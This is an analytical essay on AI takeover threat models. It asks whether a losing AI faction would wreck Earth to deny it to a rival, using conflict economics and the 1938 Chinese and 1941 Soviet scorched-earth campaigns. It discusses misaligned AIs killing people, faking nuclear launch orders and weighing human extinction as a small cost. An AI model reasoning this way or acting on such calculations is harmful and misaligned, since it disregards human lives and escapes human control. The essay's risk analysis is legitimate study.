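# Scorched Earth in a War Between AI Systems: Would a Losing Side Destroy Earth to Keep It from a Rival?

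## The question and why rivalry changes it

Scorched earth is the destruction of things an enemy could use, usually by a side that is retreating from them. Armies have practised it for about 2,500 years, mostly on crops, wells, bridges and towns. If AI systems fought one another for control of the solar system, a losing side could face a choice between destroying Earth and leaving it to a rival. Writers on AI risk have often discussed AIs that ruin Earth by using it up, but they have said much less about an AI that ruins Earth to keep it from another AI.

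In this scenario, humans have lost control of the most capable AI systems, which have split into two factions. Each faction is a group of AI systems, with or without human allies, that acts together toward shared goals. Each owns mines, power stations, chip factories and robots on Earth and has begun to build in space. One faction is losing the war on Earth and expects to lose its last sites there within weeks. It still holds bases on the Moon and among the asteroids, and it may yet win the larger contest for the Sun's energy and the other planets. The losing faction can leave Earth as it is, in which case its rival will own an industrial planet. It can strip Earth by removing movable resources and industry before the rival arrives. Or it can wreck what it leaves behind, up to and including the conditions that keep people alive.

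The question arises only if there are at least two AIs of roughly comparable strength. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the most powerful AIs will probably come from states that want more international influence, and states that do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. AIs built by rival states would begin as rivals and might remain rivals after they stopped obeying anyone. If one AI pulled far ahead of all the others, it would have no rival to keep Earth from.

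### Racing, denial and threats

Three different dangers could leave Earth in much the same condition, so it is easy to run them together.

Racing means using up resources quickly to get ahead of a rival. A racing faction wants Earth's output, and any ruin is a by-product. It might cover the continents with factories and let their waste heat cook the oceans, because building more carefully would take longer.

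Resource denial is any act meant to keep a resource from a rival, whether by destroying, disabling, removing or blocking it. Scorched earth and stripping are both forms of it. A faction that burns a factory gains only because the other side no longer has it.

A side making a deterrent threat promises to destroy Earth if its rival attacks, but hopes never to do so. The threat has worked if Earth is left unharmed. The danger is that the rival attacks, by mistake or because it does not believe the threat, and the threatening side then carries it out.

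Racing does the most harm while both factions are growing on Earth, denial becomes tempting when one is about to be driven out, and a threat is most useful before any attack has begun.

An AI could also destroy things out of spite, without any strategic reason. Spite means wanting a rival to lose for its own sake, even if that leaves oneself worse off. In a discussion below *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he was arguing only about whether AIs would be indifferent to people, and was leaving aside spite and other hostile preferences.

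Russia's defense against Napoleon in 1812 is an example of denial by an ordinary army. The Russians gave up Moscow without a further battle as he approached. Of about 270,000 inhabitants, between 6,200 and 10,000 civilians stayed. The governor, Count Fyodor Rostopchin, had ordered the city's fire-fighting equipment removed or destroyed. Fires broke out on 14 September, the day the French entered, and burned about three-quarters of the city within four days. Most historians now blame the Russian strategy for the first fires, although Tolstoy suggested in *War and Peace* that a deserted wooden city full of soldiers would have burned anyway. The French, short of provisions, left on 19 October.

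The French army lived largely off what it captured, and it could not rebuild Moscow before winter. The repair time, which is how long a captor needs to bring a wrecked asset back into use, was longer than Napoleon could wait. Meanwhile the Russian army camped to the south-west and drew food and reinforcements from provinces the French had not reached. Russia made a denial gain, which is the rise in a side's chance of winning the whole contest when its rival does not get the asset. To make a similar gain by destroying Earth, a departing faction would need a rival that could not repair the planet quickly and a base of its own somewhere else.

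### What a few days are worth

An AI with no rivals would give up almost nothing by sparing Earth. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at a little under half a billionth. He does not think the small amount would save anyone. He compares asking for that sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, a request Arnault would refuse.

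Soares had made a related case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), arguing that an AI wholly indifferent to people would take the energy in living things as well as the energy in the Sun, since it could use both. Christiano guessed in the comments that killing everyone would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth livable would delay its growth by "more like a month than a year". He argued that with so little to gain, an AI with even a very faint preference for human survival would spare people, and he thought Soares should be arguing about whether AIs would have one.

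War makes short delays matter more to AIs. Christiano argues that a society of AIs gains next to nothing in the long run by growing a couple of days faster, because the resources will still be there. But a single faction that grows a couple of days faster than its rival may end up with a much larger share of them. Factions at war might therefore develop at full speed, or seize what people own, even if none of them were hostile to people.

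A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose two factions have equal industries that double every 30 days, and one stops growing for 30 days to move people to safety. It then has half as much industry as its rival, and its share of the total has fallen from a half to a third. If both had stopped, each would still have half, and together they would have lost almost nothing by the delay. The effect depends heavily on the growth rate. If industry doubled once a year, the same pause would leave the careful faction with about 94% of its rival's industry, and a racing faction would have a much weaker excuse.

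Christiano called conflict between powerful AI systems "the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover". He also thought weak AIs might kill a great many people while taking over, for instance by carrying out threats made to force humans to back down, and that AIs might want something specific that is incompatible with people, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. He ranked plain indifference, the basis of Soares's argument, below all of these.

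Soares replied that he did not particularly expect drawn-out resource fights. He attributed the disagreement to a more basic one about how hard it is for a single AI to gain an advantage so decisive that any conflict is short. That does seem to be the crux, and neither of them offered much evidence on it. Both also said they had not thought much about the subject, so the exchange is better evidence of which assumptions matter than of what would happen.

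If Soares is right that one side would win quickly and totally, there would be little time for a race to wreck anything. The loser would also gain nothing by destroying Earth to deny it to the winner, because it would have no wider war left to win. It might still destroy Earth, but only to carry out an earlier threat or out of spite. The scenario, in which the loser retreats but is still strong in space, fits the longer, more even war Christiano had in mind.

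### How many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt estimated the wider danger from AI takeover in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025. By a takeover he means that misaligned AIs, ones that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seize effectively all power. He guesses that if this happens, around 50% of living people die in expectation, and literal human extinction is about 25% likely. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

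He attributes the deaths to three causes. The largest is industrial expansion, in which AIs boil the oceans, consume the biosphere for energy and material, or dismantle Earth altogether. He gives this about a 25% chance of killing a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance of extinction. People may also die in the takeover itself, because killing them makes the takeover more likely to succeed or makes power easier to keep. If industrial expansion has not already caused extinction, he expects takeover to kill about a quarter of people, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. Finally, AIs may actively want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

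These numbers would be much higher if Greenblatt did not think the AIs could keep people alive with so few resources. He thinks doing so would probably delay their expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Such a delay would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, by his estimate. Leaving Earth undamaged and growing in space instead would delay them longer, but he wrote in the comments below *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that he expected less than three years and probably less than one. It could then be enough for the AIs to care very slightly about keeping people alive, or for someone else to care and compensate them for doing it.

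Greenblatt lists exceptions, and one of them is the two-faction case. A slight wish to spare people would not be enough if several AIs were competing in a massive industrial race and could not coordinate, and if sparing people would take up a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. Both conditions have to hold. He gave roughly 20% to all the ways a slight wish might fail, including impatient AIs and AIs that blunder, so the figure is not an estimate for racing alone. His exception depends on whether rival factions could agree to spare Earth, which is a separate question.

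In a later comment he was more pessimistic, putting the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something about as bad to them, at perhaps 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026 on the forum LessWrong, expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and would either beat the AI early or give it cause to exterminate them. He therefore doubts that billions would die as a side effect of the AI's construction while the rest survived. Levin was not writing about rival AIs, but if he is right about resistance, an AI faction at war would have a further reason to attack people, who might otherwise slow it down or help its enemy.

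### The further step to denial

Christiano and Greenblatt both write about racing, and about killing or robbing people to get ahead. In these exchanges, neither argues that an AI would destroy Earth to keep it from another AI, and that doesn't follow from what they say. A faction that is racing only has to value speed above the people in its way, whereas one that destroys Earth to deny it to a rival gives up whatever it could still have got from the planet, based on a judgement about how much the rival would benefit.

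A few arguments in the same discussions come close. Soares gave a second reason for an AI to kill people, because humanity had just built one superintelligence and might build another. Killing them would be a kind of denial, since it would remove the means of making a rival, but the AI would be winning, and its target would be the builders. Another commenter on the same post thought the killing unnecessary, because assigning several superintelligent police to every human would take trivial resources.

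A commenter on Greenblatt's post described a scenario closer to scorched earth. An AI that feared another AI would move first might start a nuclear war, perhaps by faking human launch orders, provided it kept enough robots, power and factories to rebuild. Rivalry would make such a risky plan more attractive. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill fewer than a quarter of people. Whatever the death toll, the AI would be trying to gain power and would want what remained for itself.

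Rivalry can also work in people's favour. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that steals from humans, who can move part of their productive capacity to a rival that steals less. They leave for good if the theft begins, so the local superintelligence loses most of what it was taking. This protects people only while they produce something useful to the superintelligences.

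According to *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), the aim of denying rivals an advantage might protect people, because an AI may step in to prevent human extinction if it believes extinction would help its opponents more than itself. Scorched earth follows the same logic but has the opposite result for people on the ground. An AI needs some strength in a place to guard anything there, however. A faction that is losing its last sites on Earth can no longer block its rival there, so it can deny the rival things only by removing or destroying them.

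## When destroying a contested asset pays

Economists who study conflict estimate each side's chance of winning with a formula called a contest success function. In the simplest version, a side's chance is the strength it commits divided by the total both sides commit, so a side with 10 units facing a rival with 30 has a one in four chance of winning. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a retreating side gains by keeping a factory from its rival.

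The economist Gordon Tullock devised the formula to study rent-seeking, in which people or firms spend money competing for a favour such as a licence or a subsidy. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that wars, strikes, lawsuits and sibling rivalries have much the same structure. The formula's result can be read as either a side's chance of taking everything or the share it ends up with. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) uses the second reading, with each player's share proportional to what it commits.

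Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) describe one argument for the formula in *Economics of Conflict*. If luck multiplies each side's strength by a random amount drawn from an exponential distribution, and the side with the larger product wins, the odds are exactly those in the formula. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the theoretical arguments for such functions into four kinds, and the ratio formula can be derived in all four ways. The evidence from actual wars is much thinner, and in 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates. The percentages below are therefore useful mainly for finding out which quantities matter, not as forecasts.

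### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, one side is about to lose an industrial region. It has 10 units of strength elsewhere, its rival has 30, and the industry is worth 20 units to whoever holds it. If the retreating side leaves the industry intact, the rival will have 50 units, and the retreating side's chance of winning the wider war will be 10/60, or 17%. If it destroys the industry, the rival stays at 30 and the chance is 10/40, or 25%. The denial gain is the difference, about 8 percentage points. If the rival repairs half of the destroyed industry, the chance is 10/50, or 20%, and the gain shrinks to about 3 points.

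For a retreating side with strength *a*, a rival with strength *b* and an asset worth *v*, the denial gain from total destruction is *a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*/(*a* + *b* + *v*). Destruction multiplies the retreating side's chance of winning by 1 + *v*/(*a* + *b*), which is 1.5 in the example, so the asset's size relative to everything the two sides hold elsewhere matters a great deal.

| Strength elsewhere (retreating side, rival) | Industry | Chance if left intact | Chance if destroyed | Denial gain |
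|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30 | 20 | 16.7% | 25% | 8.3 points |
| 10, 30, captor repairs half | 20 | 16.7% | 20% | 3.3 points |
| 1,000, 3,000 | 20 | 24.9% | 25% | 0.1 points |
| 0, 30 | 20 | 0% | 0% | none |

With 1,000 and 3,000 units elsewhere, the same industry changes the chance of winning by about a tenth of a percentage point. Multiplying both sides' strength by the same number leaves the odds unchanged, as de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*. The denial gain nearly vanishes because the industry stays at 20 units while the units elsewhere grow a hundredfold. Whether Earth would be 20 units beside 40 or beside 4,000 depends on how far the factions had already spread into space.

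A side with no assets elsewhere has no chance of winning whether or not it destroys the contested industry, so it has no strategic reason to destroy anything.

The gain is also small for a side that is nearly beaten, and it shrinks again for one that is far ahead. With the same rival and the same industry at stake, a side with 1 unit elsewhere would gain about 1 point, a side with 39 units nearly 13 points, and a side with 300 units about 5. The incentive is therefore strongest for a side that is losing one region but still roughly matches its rival overall.

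The effect of repair time depends on when the decisive fighting happens. If the war ends before the captor has rebuilt anything, the retreating side gets the full benefit of denying the asset to its rival. If the captor finishes rebuilding first, the retreating side benefits only from what its rival spent on repairs and lost in output.

Growth makes this loss of output more serious. Suppose both sides' industries double every 30 days, and the captor needs 30 days to get the wrecked industry running. The captured industry will always be one doubling behind, and so worth half what it would have been without the destruction. The retreating side's chance stays at 20% however long the war lasts. If repair takes 60 days, the chance is 22%. But if industry doubles only once a year, a 30-day repair leaves the chance at about 17%, almost the same as with no destruction.

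*Endogenous Strength in Conflicts* (Beviá and Corchón, 2010) models a contest with two rounds, in which the share each side wins in the first affects its strength in the second. When the link between the rounds is as strong as it can be, the stronger side becomes stronger still, which Beviá and Corchón call the "avalanche effect". When the link is weaker and the sides are very unequal, the weaker side catches up somewhat. If the captor can use captured industry directly in the next round of fighting, that industry is worth more to it than its size at capture suggests.

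### How far the answer depends on the formula

A common variant raises each side's strength to a power before comparing them. A power above 1 gives the stronger side better odds than its share of resources, and a power below 1 does the same for the weaker side. Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017), in *The Strategy of Conquest*, call these contests rich-rewarding and poor-rewarding. De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues, drawing on their work, associate rich-rewarding contests with conventional war and poor-rewarding ones with guerrilla war.

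With a power of 2, destroying the industry in the example raises the retreating side's chance from about 4% to 10%. That is a gain of only 6 points, and a still higher power would shrink it further. Hirshleifer treats Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat, published in 1916, as the limiting case of the ratio formula. In them, the larger force always wins once both forces are adjusted for fighting effectiveness. In a contest this decisive, destroying the industry helps only if it makes the retreating side the larger one. A side with 10 units would lose to 30 as surely as to 50 and would gain nothing, while a side with 40 units would go from certain defeat to certain victory.

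Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, finds something similar for a defender deciding before a war how to spend its military budget. It can build forces that reduce the attacker's chance of winning, or weapons that hurt the attacker's civilians and economy. With a power above 1, a very weak defender barely changes the odds by building such forces, so it does best to spend everything on the weapons. A very weak AI faction might likewise gain more from threatening to wreck Earth than from wrecking it.

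Hirshleifer had doubts about the ratio formula, in which a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little its opponent commits. He thought it suited a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. Where there are refuges, where information is poor, or where the victor grows tired or distracted, he preferred a formula based on the difference between the two sides' strength, which gives even a side with no forces some chance.

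With one of the settings that Hirshleifer plotted, the retreating side in the example still has a 17% chance of winning if the industry survives, but a 31% chance if it does not. A side with nothing elsewhere would raise its chance from 12% to 23% by destroying the industry. So the rule that a beaten side has no strategic reason to destroy holds only when that side has no chance of winning. A faction with machines hidden where its rival could not easily find them would still have a reason to destroy the industry, even if it had no army left.

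The simplest formula also doesn't account for which side is defending. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version that gives one side's strength more weight. If the retreating side's units counted three times as much because it was defending its remaining bases, destroying the industry would raise its chance of winning from 37.5% to 50%. They also mention a version that allows for a draw, which between AI factions might mean that each kept part of the solar system. Destroying Earth would then serve more to weaken a permanent neighbour than to win.

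### What destruction costs the side that does it

Demolition takes effort that the retreating side could put into fighting or escaping. In the example, it could use up to 4 of its 10 units on demolition before it was worse off than if it had left. If the captor could repair half the damage, the limit would fall to 2.

Destroying the industry would also help any other faction in the war. If a third faction had 20 units, the destruction would raise the retreating side's chance from 12.5% to about 17%, and the third faction's from 25% to about 33% without its giving anything up. The more factions there are, the more each might prefer to leave the destruction to another.

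A larger loss is the asset itself, which the side cannot recover if it goes on to win. Dziubiński and colleagues model wars in which the winner takes all the loser's resources. Under the simplest formula, their rulers are indifferent between war and peace, because on average each ends up with what it started with. In the example, the side is likewise no better off on average for destroying the asset. A one-in-six chance of holding all 60 units is worth 10 units on average, and so is a one-in-four chance of holding the remaining 40, because the better odds exactly make up for the smaller prize. A side that wanted only to own as much industry as possible would therefore gain nothing by scorched earth.

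Raising each side's strength to a power breaks the tie. Destruction increases the retreating side's expected holdings from 2.3 units to 4 when the power is 2, but reduces them from 18.5 to 14.6 when the power is one half.

Destruction also benefits the retreating side if the winner gets something worth much more than the industry the two sides are fighting with. In the example, the rest of the prize has to be worth more than 40 units, the two sides' combined remaining strength. If victory also brought the Sun's energy and the other planets, together worth 1,000 units, destroying the industry would raise the retreating side's expected winnings from 170 units to 250. Factions fighting over the solar system would probably be in this position, since almost everything they wanted would still be undeveloped and Earth's factories would matter to them mainly as a way of winning.

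The size of this gain from denial weakens Christiano's argument that a very faint preference for human survival would be enough to save people. He thought sparing them might take a billionth of an AI's resources. The smallest positive denial gain in the table, a tenth of a percentage point, is a million times larger. A faction with a faint preference might still choose to wreck the industry without killing people if it could, but that preference would not protect them much beyond that.

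Finally, a side cannot trade what it has destroyed. In a war between two sides, one side's chance of winning rises only as the other's falls, so destroying the industry in the example would cut the rival's chance from 83% to 75%. The rival should therefore be willing to give something to get the industry intact, perhaps safe passage for the retreating side or a share of the output. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show more generally that when fighting destroys part of what is at stake, both sides can do better by settling and sharing what they save. But they also find that two equal sides that cannot make lasting agreements may fight anyway, because eliminating a rival would end the need to keep arming against it. In the simplest case, if the sides care as much about the future as about the present, they prefer war unless it would destroy more than a fifth of the resource. Whether AI factions could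 make lasting agreements is a question for bargaining theory.

### When the fighting does the damage

The survey *The theory of contests* defines a contest in a way that lets the size of the prize depend on what the contestants do. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) models a war over territory as an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins. The bids are military effort, and each unit of the attacker's effort also damages the territory, leaving less for whoever wins.

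Each side picks its effort at random from a range so that its rival can't predict it. If a unit of attack costs at least as much as a unit of defence, the attacker wins less than half the time. If each unit of attack also does at least as much damage to the territory as it costs the attacker, the attacker wins less than a third of the time. The defender comes out ahead on average and the attacker only breaks even. Betto and Thomas offer this as another explanation of why defending is usually easier than attacking. Scholars tend to attribute that to long supply lines and the cost of holding seized land.

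In this model the attacker causes the damage, whereas in scorched earth the owner does. The territory's original value does not appear in the formula for the attacker's chance of winning, so a defender who burned part of the territory before the battle would make both sides fight less hard, in the same proportion, leaving the odds unchanged and the defender with less to win.

This differs from the worked example because the contested asset plays a different part in each. The territory in the auction is only a prize, and holding it does not help anyone win the next battle, whereas the industry in the worked example is a source of strength. Burning a palace that the enemy merely wants is therefore a poor way to win a war, although a credible threat to burn it if it fell might deter an attack. Burning a fuel depot that the enemy needs next month is more promising.

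Another of Betto and Thomas's examples is closer to denial. Two players value a prize equally, and each player's effort makes the prize less valuable to the other. One player has higher total costs at every level of effort. When the spoiling effect is strong enough, that player gains on average and the other only breaks even. This result is for one pair of cost functions, in which the player with higher total costs has the lower marginal cost at the top of the range of effort. Spoiling the prize can therefore help a weaker side, but the example is no evidence that it usually does.

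### Four questions for each case

These calculations suggest four questions to ask of any power that wrecked, or planned to wreck, what an enemy wanted.

A side with no armies, allies or unoccupied provinces elsewhere, and no realistic prospect of raising new forces, probably destroyed the asset for some reason other than winning. But Hirshleifer's doubts about the ratio formula are a reason to look for refuges before deciding that a side was finished.

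Whether destroying an asset is worthwhile depends partly on how large a share it makes up of everything both sides could use to fight, including supplies the captor could bring from home or buy from someone else. Destroying an oil field may ruin an army that has no other fuel but do little harm to one that has plenty.

The time a captor needs to repair a damaged asset matters only relative to how much longer the war lasts and how fast the captor's other industry is growing. Plans made beforehand can be misleading about repair time, because the destroying side has to guess how many engineers and spare parts its enemy will bring.

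The formula includes only the strength of the two sides, so a ruined harvest counts only for the soldiers it would have fed. The farmers' hunger doesn't count unless the commander also relies on them as taxpayers, recruits or voters. If AI factions did not depend on people in any of these ways, the calculation could leave out the deaths of everyone on Earth.

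## Destruction to buy time: China in 1938 and the Soviet Union in 1941

In June 1938 China's Nationalist government broke the dikes of the Yellow River to stop a Japanese army. Three years later the Soviet Union removed or wrecked factories, mines and power stations in the path of the Germans. Both governments were losing ground fast, but they still had armies and unoccupied provinces, which can make denying land and resources to an enemy worthwhile.

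### The Yellow River, June 1938

Japan captured Nanjing, the Chinese capital, in December 1937, and Chiang Kai-shek's government moved inland to Wuhan on the Yangtze. By early June 1938 Japanese troops were pushing west along a railway towards Zhengzhou, where another line ran south to Wuhan. According to the historian Micah Muscolino's *Yellow River flood, 1938-47*, the Chinese planned to cut the first railway before the Japanese reached the junction. Otherwise, he writes, Wuhan would have fallen within days and China would probably have had to surrender.

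Chinese troops failed twice to blast through the dike at Zhaokou. They then dug through it at Huayuankou, and the river broke out on 9 June, with the Japanese less than 50 km away. About a week later the gap was 400 metres wide and took some 90% of the river's flow, according to press reports collected in Steven Dutch's *The Largest Act of Environmental Warfare in History*. The Japanese had put thousands of Chinese labourers to work plugging the breaches, reportedly under Chinese fire, but soon decided it was hopeless.

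The flood stopped the march on Zhengzhou, but its other effects are disputed. Muscolino reports that some scholars credit it with postponing the fall of Wuhan by several months, and *The Forgotten Floods* (Mantle, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, puts the delay at five months. Dutch calls the breach a marginal success. The Japanese switched to an attack up the Yangtze, with the water protecting their flank while they regrouped, and took Wuhan in October, barely later than they had first planned. Dutch also says the Japanese went on to capture Zhengzhou, whereas Muscolino says the Chinese held it, so Dutch's account of the campaign calls for some caution.

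Part of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about when Wuhan would otherwise have fallen. Five months is a long delay if the city was about to fall in June, but a short one, or none, if Japan never expected to reach it before autumn.

The change of route also surprised the Chinese. *日中戦争拡大期における中国国民政府の戦争指導* (Fujii, 2024), a Japanese study of how the Nationalists ran the war, finds that they had concentrated their defences north of Wuhan because they expected an attack down the railway. Chiang still believed reports of such an attack on 12 June, three days after the breach. He did not decide that the Yangtze was the main threat until 18 June, and by 27 June the Japanese had taken the river fortress at Madang. The flood had closed the approach the Chinese were best prepared to defend. But the Nationalists, who had only 35 divisions ready for the battle in March, eventually gathered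 about 90, many of them from the armies retreating from Xuzhou.

Fujii also doubts the usual view that China was deliberately trading land for time. Chiang wanted a decisive battle near Wuhan and was still preparing to fight in its streets in late September. He agreed to withdraw only on 14 October, after a defeat to the north and two days after the Japanese landed in Guangdong. The government did fight on from Chongqing, far up the Yangtze, and Japan stopped its large offensives after taking Wuhan. But the breach looks more like a desperate attempt to survive June than part of a plan for a long war.

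The river stayed on its new course for almost nine years, until workers closed the gap in March 1947. The repair took as many as 350,000 people at its peak. This delay hardly mattered to the Japanese advance, because the army had another way to Wuhan and didn't need to close the gap first. A faction thinking of wrecking Earth would likewise have to ask whether its rival could do without Earth by using mines and factories in space.

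The flood had some lasting military value. The Japanese could not use tanks and heavy guns in the flooded country, which became part of the front line. But this barrier needed constant upkeep. When the river broke through new dikes in 1942, Nationalist commanders mobilised about 400,000 soldiers and civilians to mend them, and the work fell short because Henan was starving.

### Counting the dead

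Few Japanese soldiers drowned, and most of the dead were Chinese civilians. World's Water's *China floods Yellow River to defend from Japan* lists estimates of civilian deaths from "tens of thousands" to "one million". The lowest figures probably include only drownings, which are estimated at about 30,000 to 89,000. Hunger and disease killed many more people over the following years. Time magazine expected these later deaths in 1938, when it reported that the water had driven about 500,000 peasants from their homes.

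The best-known death toll, 893,303, comes from a study published in 1948 by the government's relief agency, which also estimated that 3.9 million people had fled. Muscolino bases his figure of more than 800,000 deaths on that study. Critics object that it did not explain how it counted and that it had to approximate the figure for Anhui, the province with the most deaths. The study gives Anhui the same death rate as neighbouring Jiangsu, 4.5%, which would fit the claim that Anhui's figure was approximated.

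Politics affected the estimates too. Mantle cites a Nationalist figure of 846,000 from 1948 and Communist figures of 470,000 from 1952 and almost 900,000 from 1972. He regards the 1972 figure as an attack on the Nationalists, and writes that many scholars now think the total was nearer 400,000.

Dutch tried to test the official total of 800,000 deaths against formulas for predicting deaths from floods. That total is about 6% of the roughly 13 million people who lived in the affected counties for which he had figures. The formulas suggest a death rate of around 15% for a flood of medium violence without warning and 1% for a mild one, so he found the total plausible. But a toll of 400,000, or 3%, also falls within that range. Dutch also points to the Banqiao dam disaster of 1975, which killed an estimated 171,000 of the 11 million people it affected. The same rate would have killed about 200,000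 people in 1938, although the 1975 flood was much shorter and soldiers brought relief straight away.

None of these totals includes everyone who died in the Henan famine of 1942 and 1943, which killed an estimated 700,000 to 3 million people. The flood had ruined farmland and driven workers away, but drought and the grain policies of both armies were also to blame.

### How the government explained it

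In discussions quoted in The China Project's *Breaching the Yellow River and the horrors of war* (2023), the commanders said it was "clearly known that the sacrifice will be great". They gave almost no warning because they feared the Japanese would speed up their advance. Muscolino puts the flood's speed at about 16 km a day, slower than most people can walk, so even a day's notice might have saved many. Some families would probably have stayed anyway, since the wheat was ripe and they were reluctant to leave it.

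Afterwards the government blamed Japanese bombers. Its film crews staged a bombing of the dike and filmed soldiers and villagers pretending to close the gap. Foreign reporters doubted this because the flood lay where it would hinder Japan. When the truth came out after 1945, the Nationalists presented the flood as a sacrifice by the Chinese people to save the nation.

### The Soviet Union, 1941

The Soviet government set up an evacuation council on 24 June 1941, two days after Germany invaded. A directive of 29 June required officials near the front to leave the enemy no locomotive, wagon, kilogram of grain or litre of fuel, to drive the cattle east, and to destroy any valuable property they could not remove. Stalin repeated the instructions to the whole country by radio on 3 July.

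By the official count, Soviet authorities moved 1,523 industrial plants in the second half of 1941, including 1,360 large ones. The Urals received 667, Kazakhstan and Central Asia received 308, and the rest went to the Volga and Siberia. It is hard to tell from the count how complete each plant was when it arrived. Some trains carried whole production lines, but others lost machinery on the way or delivered it to sites with no buildings or electricity.

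Some evacuated factories restarted quickly. The last train left the Kharkiv tank works in October 1941, and by the end of December its workers had built 25 tanks at a railway-wagon factory in Nizhny Tagil, in the Urals. Engine-makers from Leningrad and Kharkiv moved to Sverdlovsk, also in the Urals, and in 1942 were building more than 20 engines a day. Many other plants took much longer to resume production.

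Stripping factories reduced output, because machines produced nothing while they were being moved. Soviet industrial output in November 1941 was less than half what it had been in June, although much of the fall came from losing territory. The Soviet Union could withstand this because the Germans did not reach the Urals, where much of the machinery was still in crates that winter.

### The Dnieper dam and the Donbas

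The dam at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine held back the Dnieper and fed one of Europe's largest power stations, with a capacity of about 560 megawatts. On 18 August, as German troops reached the west bank, Soviet engineers blew a hole in the dam. They had not warned the people downstream, and the wave drowned civilians and Soviet soldiers. Estimates of the dead range from several thousand to 100,000, and nobody made a reliable count.

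The explosion also removed the easiest crossing. Soviet troops held the east bank for about six more weeks, while workers dismantled the steelworks there and sent it east in thousands of wagonloads.

The Germans seem to have needed more than a year to get the power station running again. They lost Zaporizhzhia in October 1943, so they got less than a year of partial output from the station. They blew up the dam themselves as they left. The Soviet demolition had deprived them of the station for most of the time they held it.

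The Donbas, the coalfield to the east, had produced about 94 million tonnes in 1940, well over half of all Soviet coal. Its deep mines needed constant pumping, so when retreating crews removed or wrecked the pumps and lifting gear, groundwater filled the shafts. To reopen a mine, the Germans had to bring in electricity and pumps, drain it, and then repair the tunnels. The damage compounded because the pumps needed electricity, and coal-fired power stations needed coal from the mines.

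The Germans took the western Donbas in October 1941 and most of the rest in July 1942, and the Red Army drove them out by September 1943. The usual estimate is that they mined only about 4 million tonnes of coal in that time, roughly 2% of what the region would normally have produced in two years. Germany had to send coal into Ukraine to keep its trains running there.

The demolitions were only partly responsible for the shortfall. Many miners had fled or gone east, and those who stayed were hungry. The Germans shipped large numbers of Ukrainians to work in Germany, and the mines competed with the army for trains and machinery. Germany had expected a short war and made few plans to restore Ukrainian heavy industry. Historians of the occupation generally list these causes without estimating how much each contributed.

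The Soviet recovery offers a rough way to separate the effect of flooding from that of shortages. The Germans wrecked the mines again as they retreated, yet within a little over two years the Soviets had restored output to about 38 million tonnes of coal in 1945, around 40% of the 1940 level. Flooding alone therefore cannot explain why the Germans produced so little. It probably explains most of the first winter, but by 1943 the lack of workers, food and equipment may have mattered more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Germans, who had less time and faced renewed fighting in the Donbas early in 1943.

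Nikopol, a manganese-mining district on the Dnieper, is another example. The Soviets damaged its mines too, but Germany badly needed manganese for steel and worked to restore them, and they became one of Germany's main sources of the metal. How long a captor takes to repair something therefore depends partly on how much the captor wants it, which a retreating side may not know in advance.

### Moving and wrecking together

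The Soviet directive of 29 June ordered officials to move what they could and destroy the rest. At Zaporizhzhia, demolishing the dam gave workers time to remove the steelworks. China did something similar on a smaller scale, shipping hundreds of factories inland in 1937 and 1938, including machinery from the ironworks at Wuhan. Any weeks the flood gained helped with the last of this work.

The worked example of a contested industrial region, with 10 units of strength against 30, shows why a retreating side might combine moving industry with destroying it. Destroying all 20 units of industry gave the retreating side a 25% chance of winning. Moving 5 units to safety and leaving the other 15 intact would give the same chance, because the retreating side would then have 15 units against 45. Moving 5 and destroying 15 would raise its chance to 33%.

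The figures leave out the cost of transport and the months when the machinery is idle. Even so, they suggest that a retreating side should remove its machinery first and concentrate demolition where it gains time to remove more. An AI faction leaving Earth might likewise do most of its damage along its rival's route to the launch sites, and wreck the factories only after the last loads had left. But lifting heavy industry into space would be much harder than moving it by train, so the faction might have far more left to destroy.

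### The people left behind

The Soviet authorities evacuated about 16 million people, giving priority to skilled workers, officials and their families. More than 60 million others came under German occupation. Carrying out the directive in full would have left them without grain, livestock or fuel. In November 1941 Stalin went further and ordered the burning of villages for 40 to 60 km behind the German lines to deny German soldiers shelter from the cold, which would have left the villagers without shelter too.

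Officials did not carry out these orders everywhere. Destroying food made shortages worse, but the Germans were responsible for much of the hunger that followed. Before the invasion, German planners had intended to feed their army with Soviet grain and let Soviet cities starve, and during the occupation the Germans decided who got food.

The flood in China was even more disproportionate, killing hundreds of thousands of civilians and very few enemy soldiers. The government that ordered it had already arranged its own retreat. Neither government wanted these deaths, but both accepted them in order to keep fighting.

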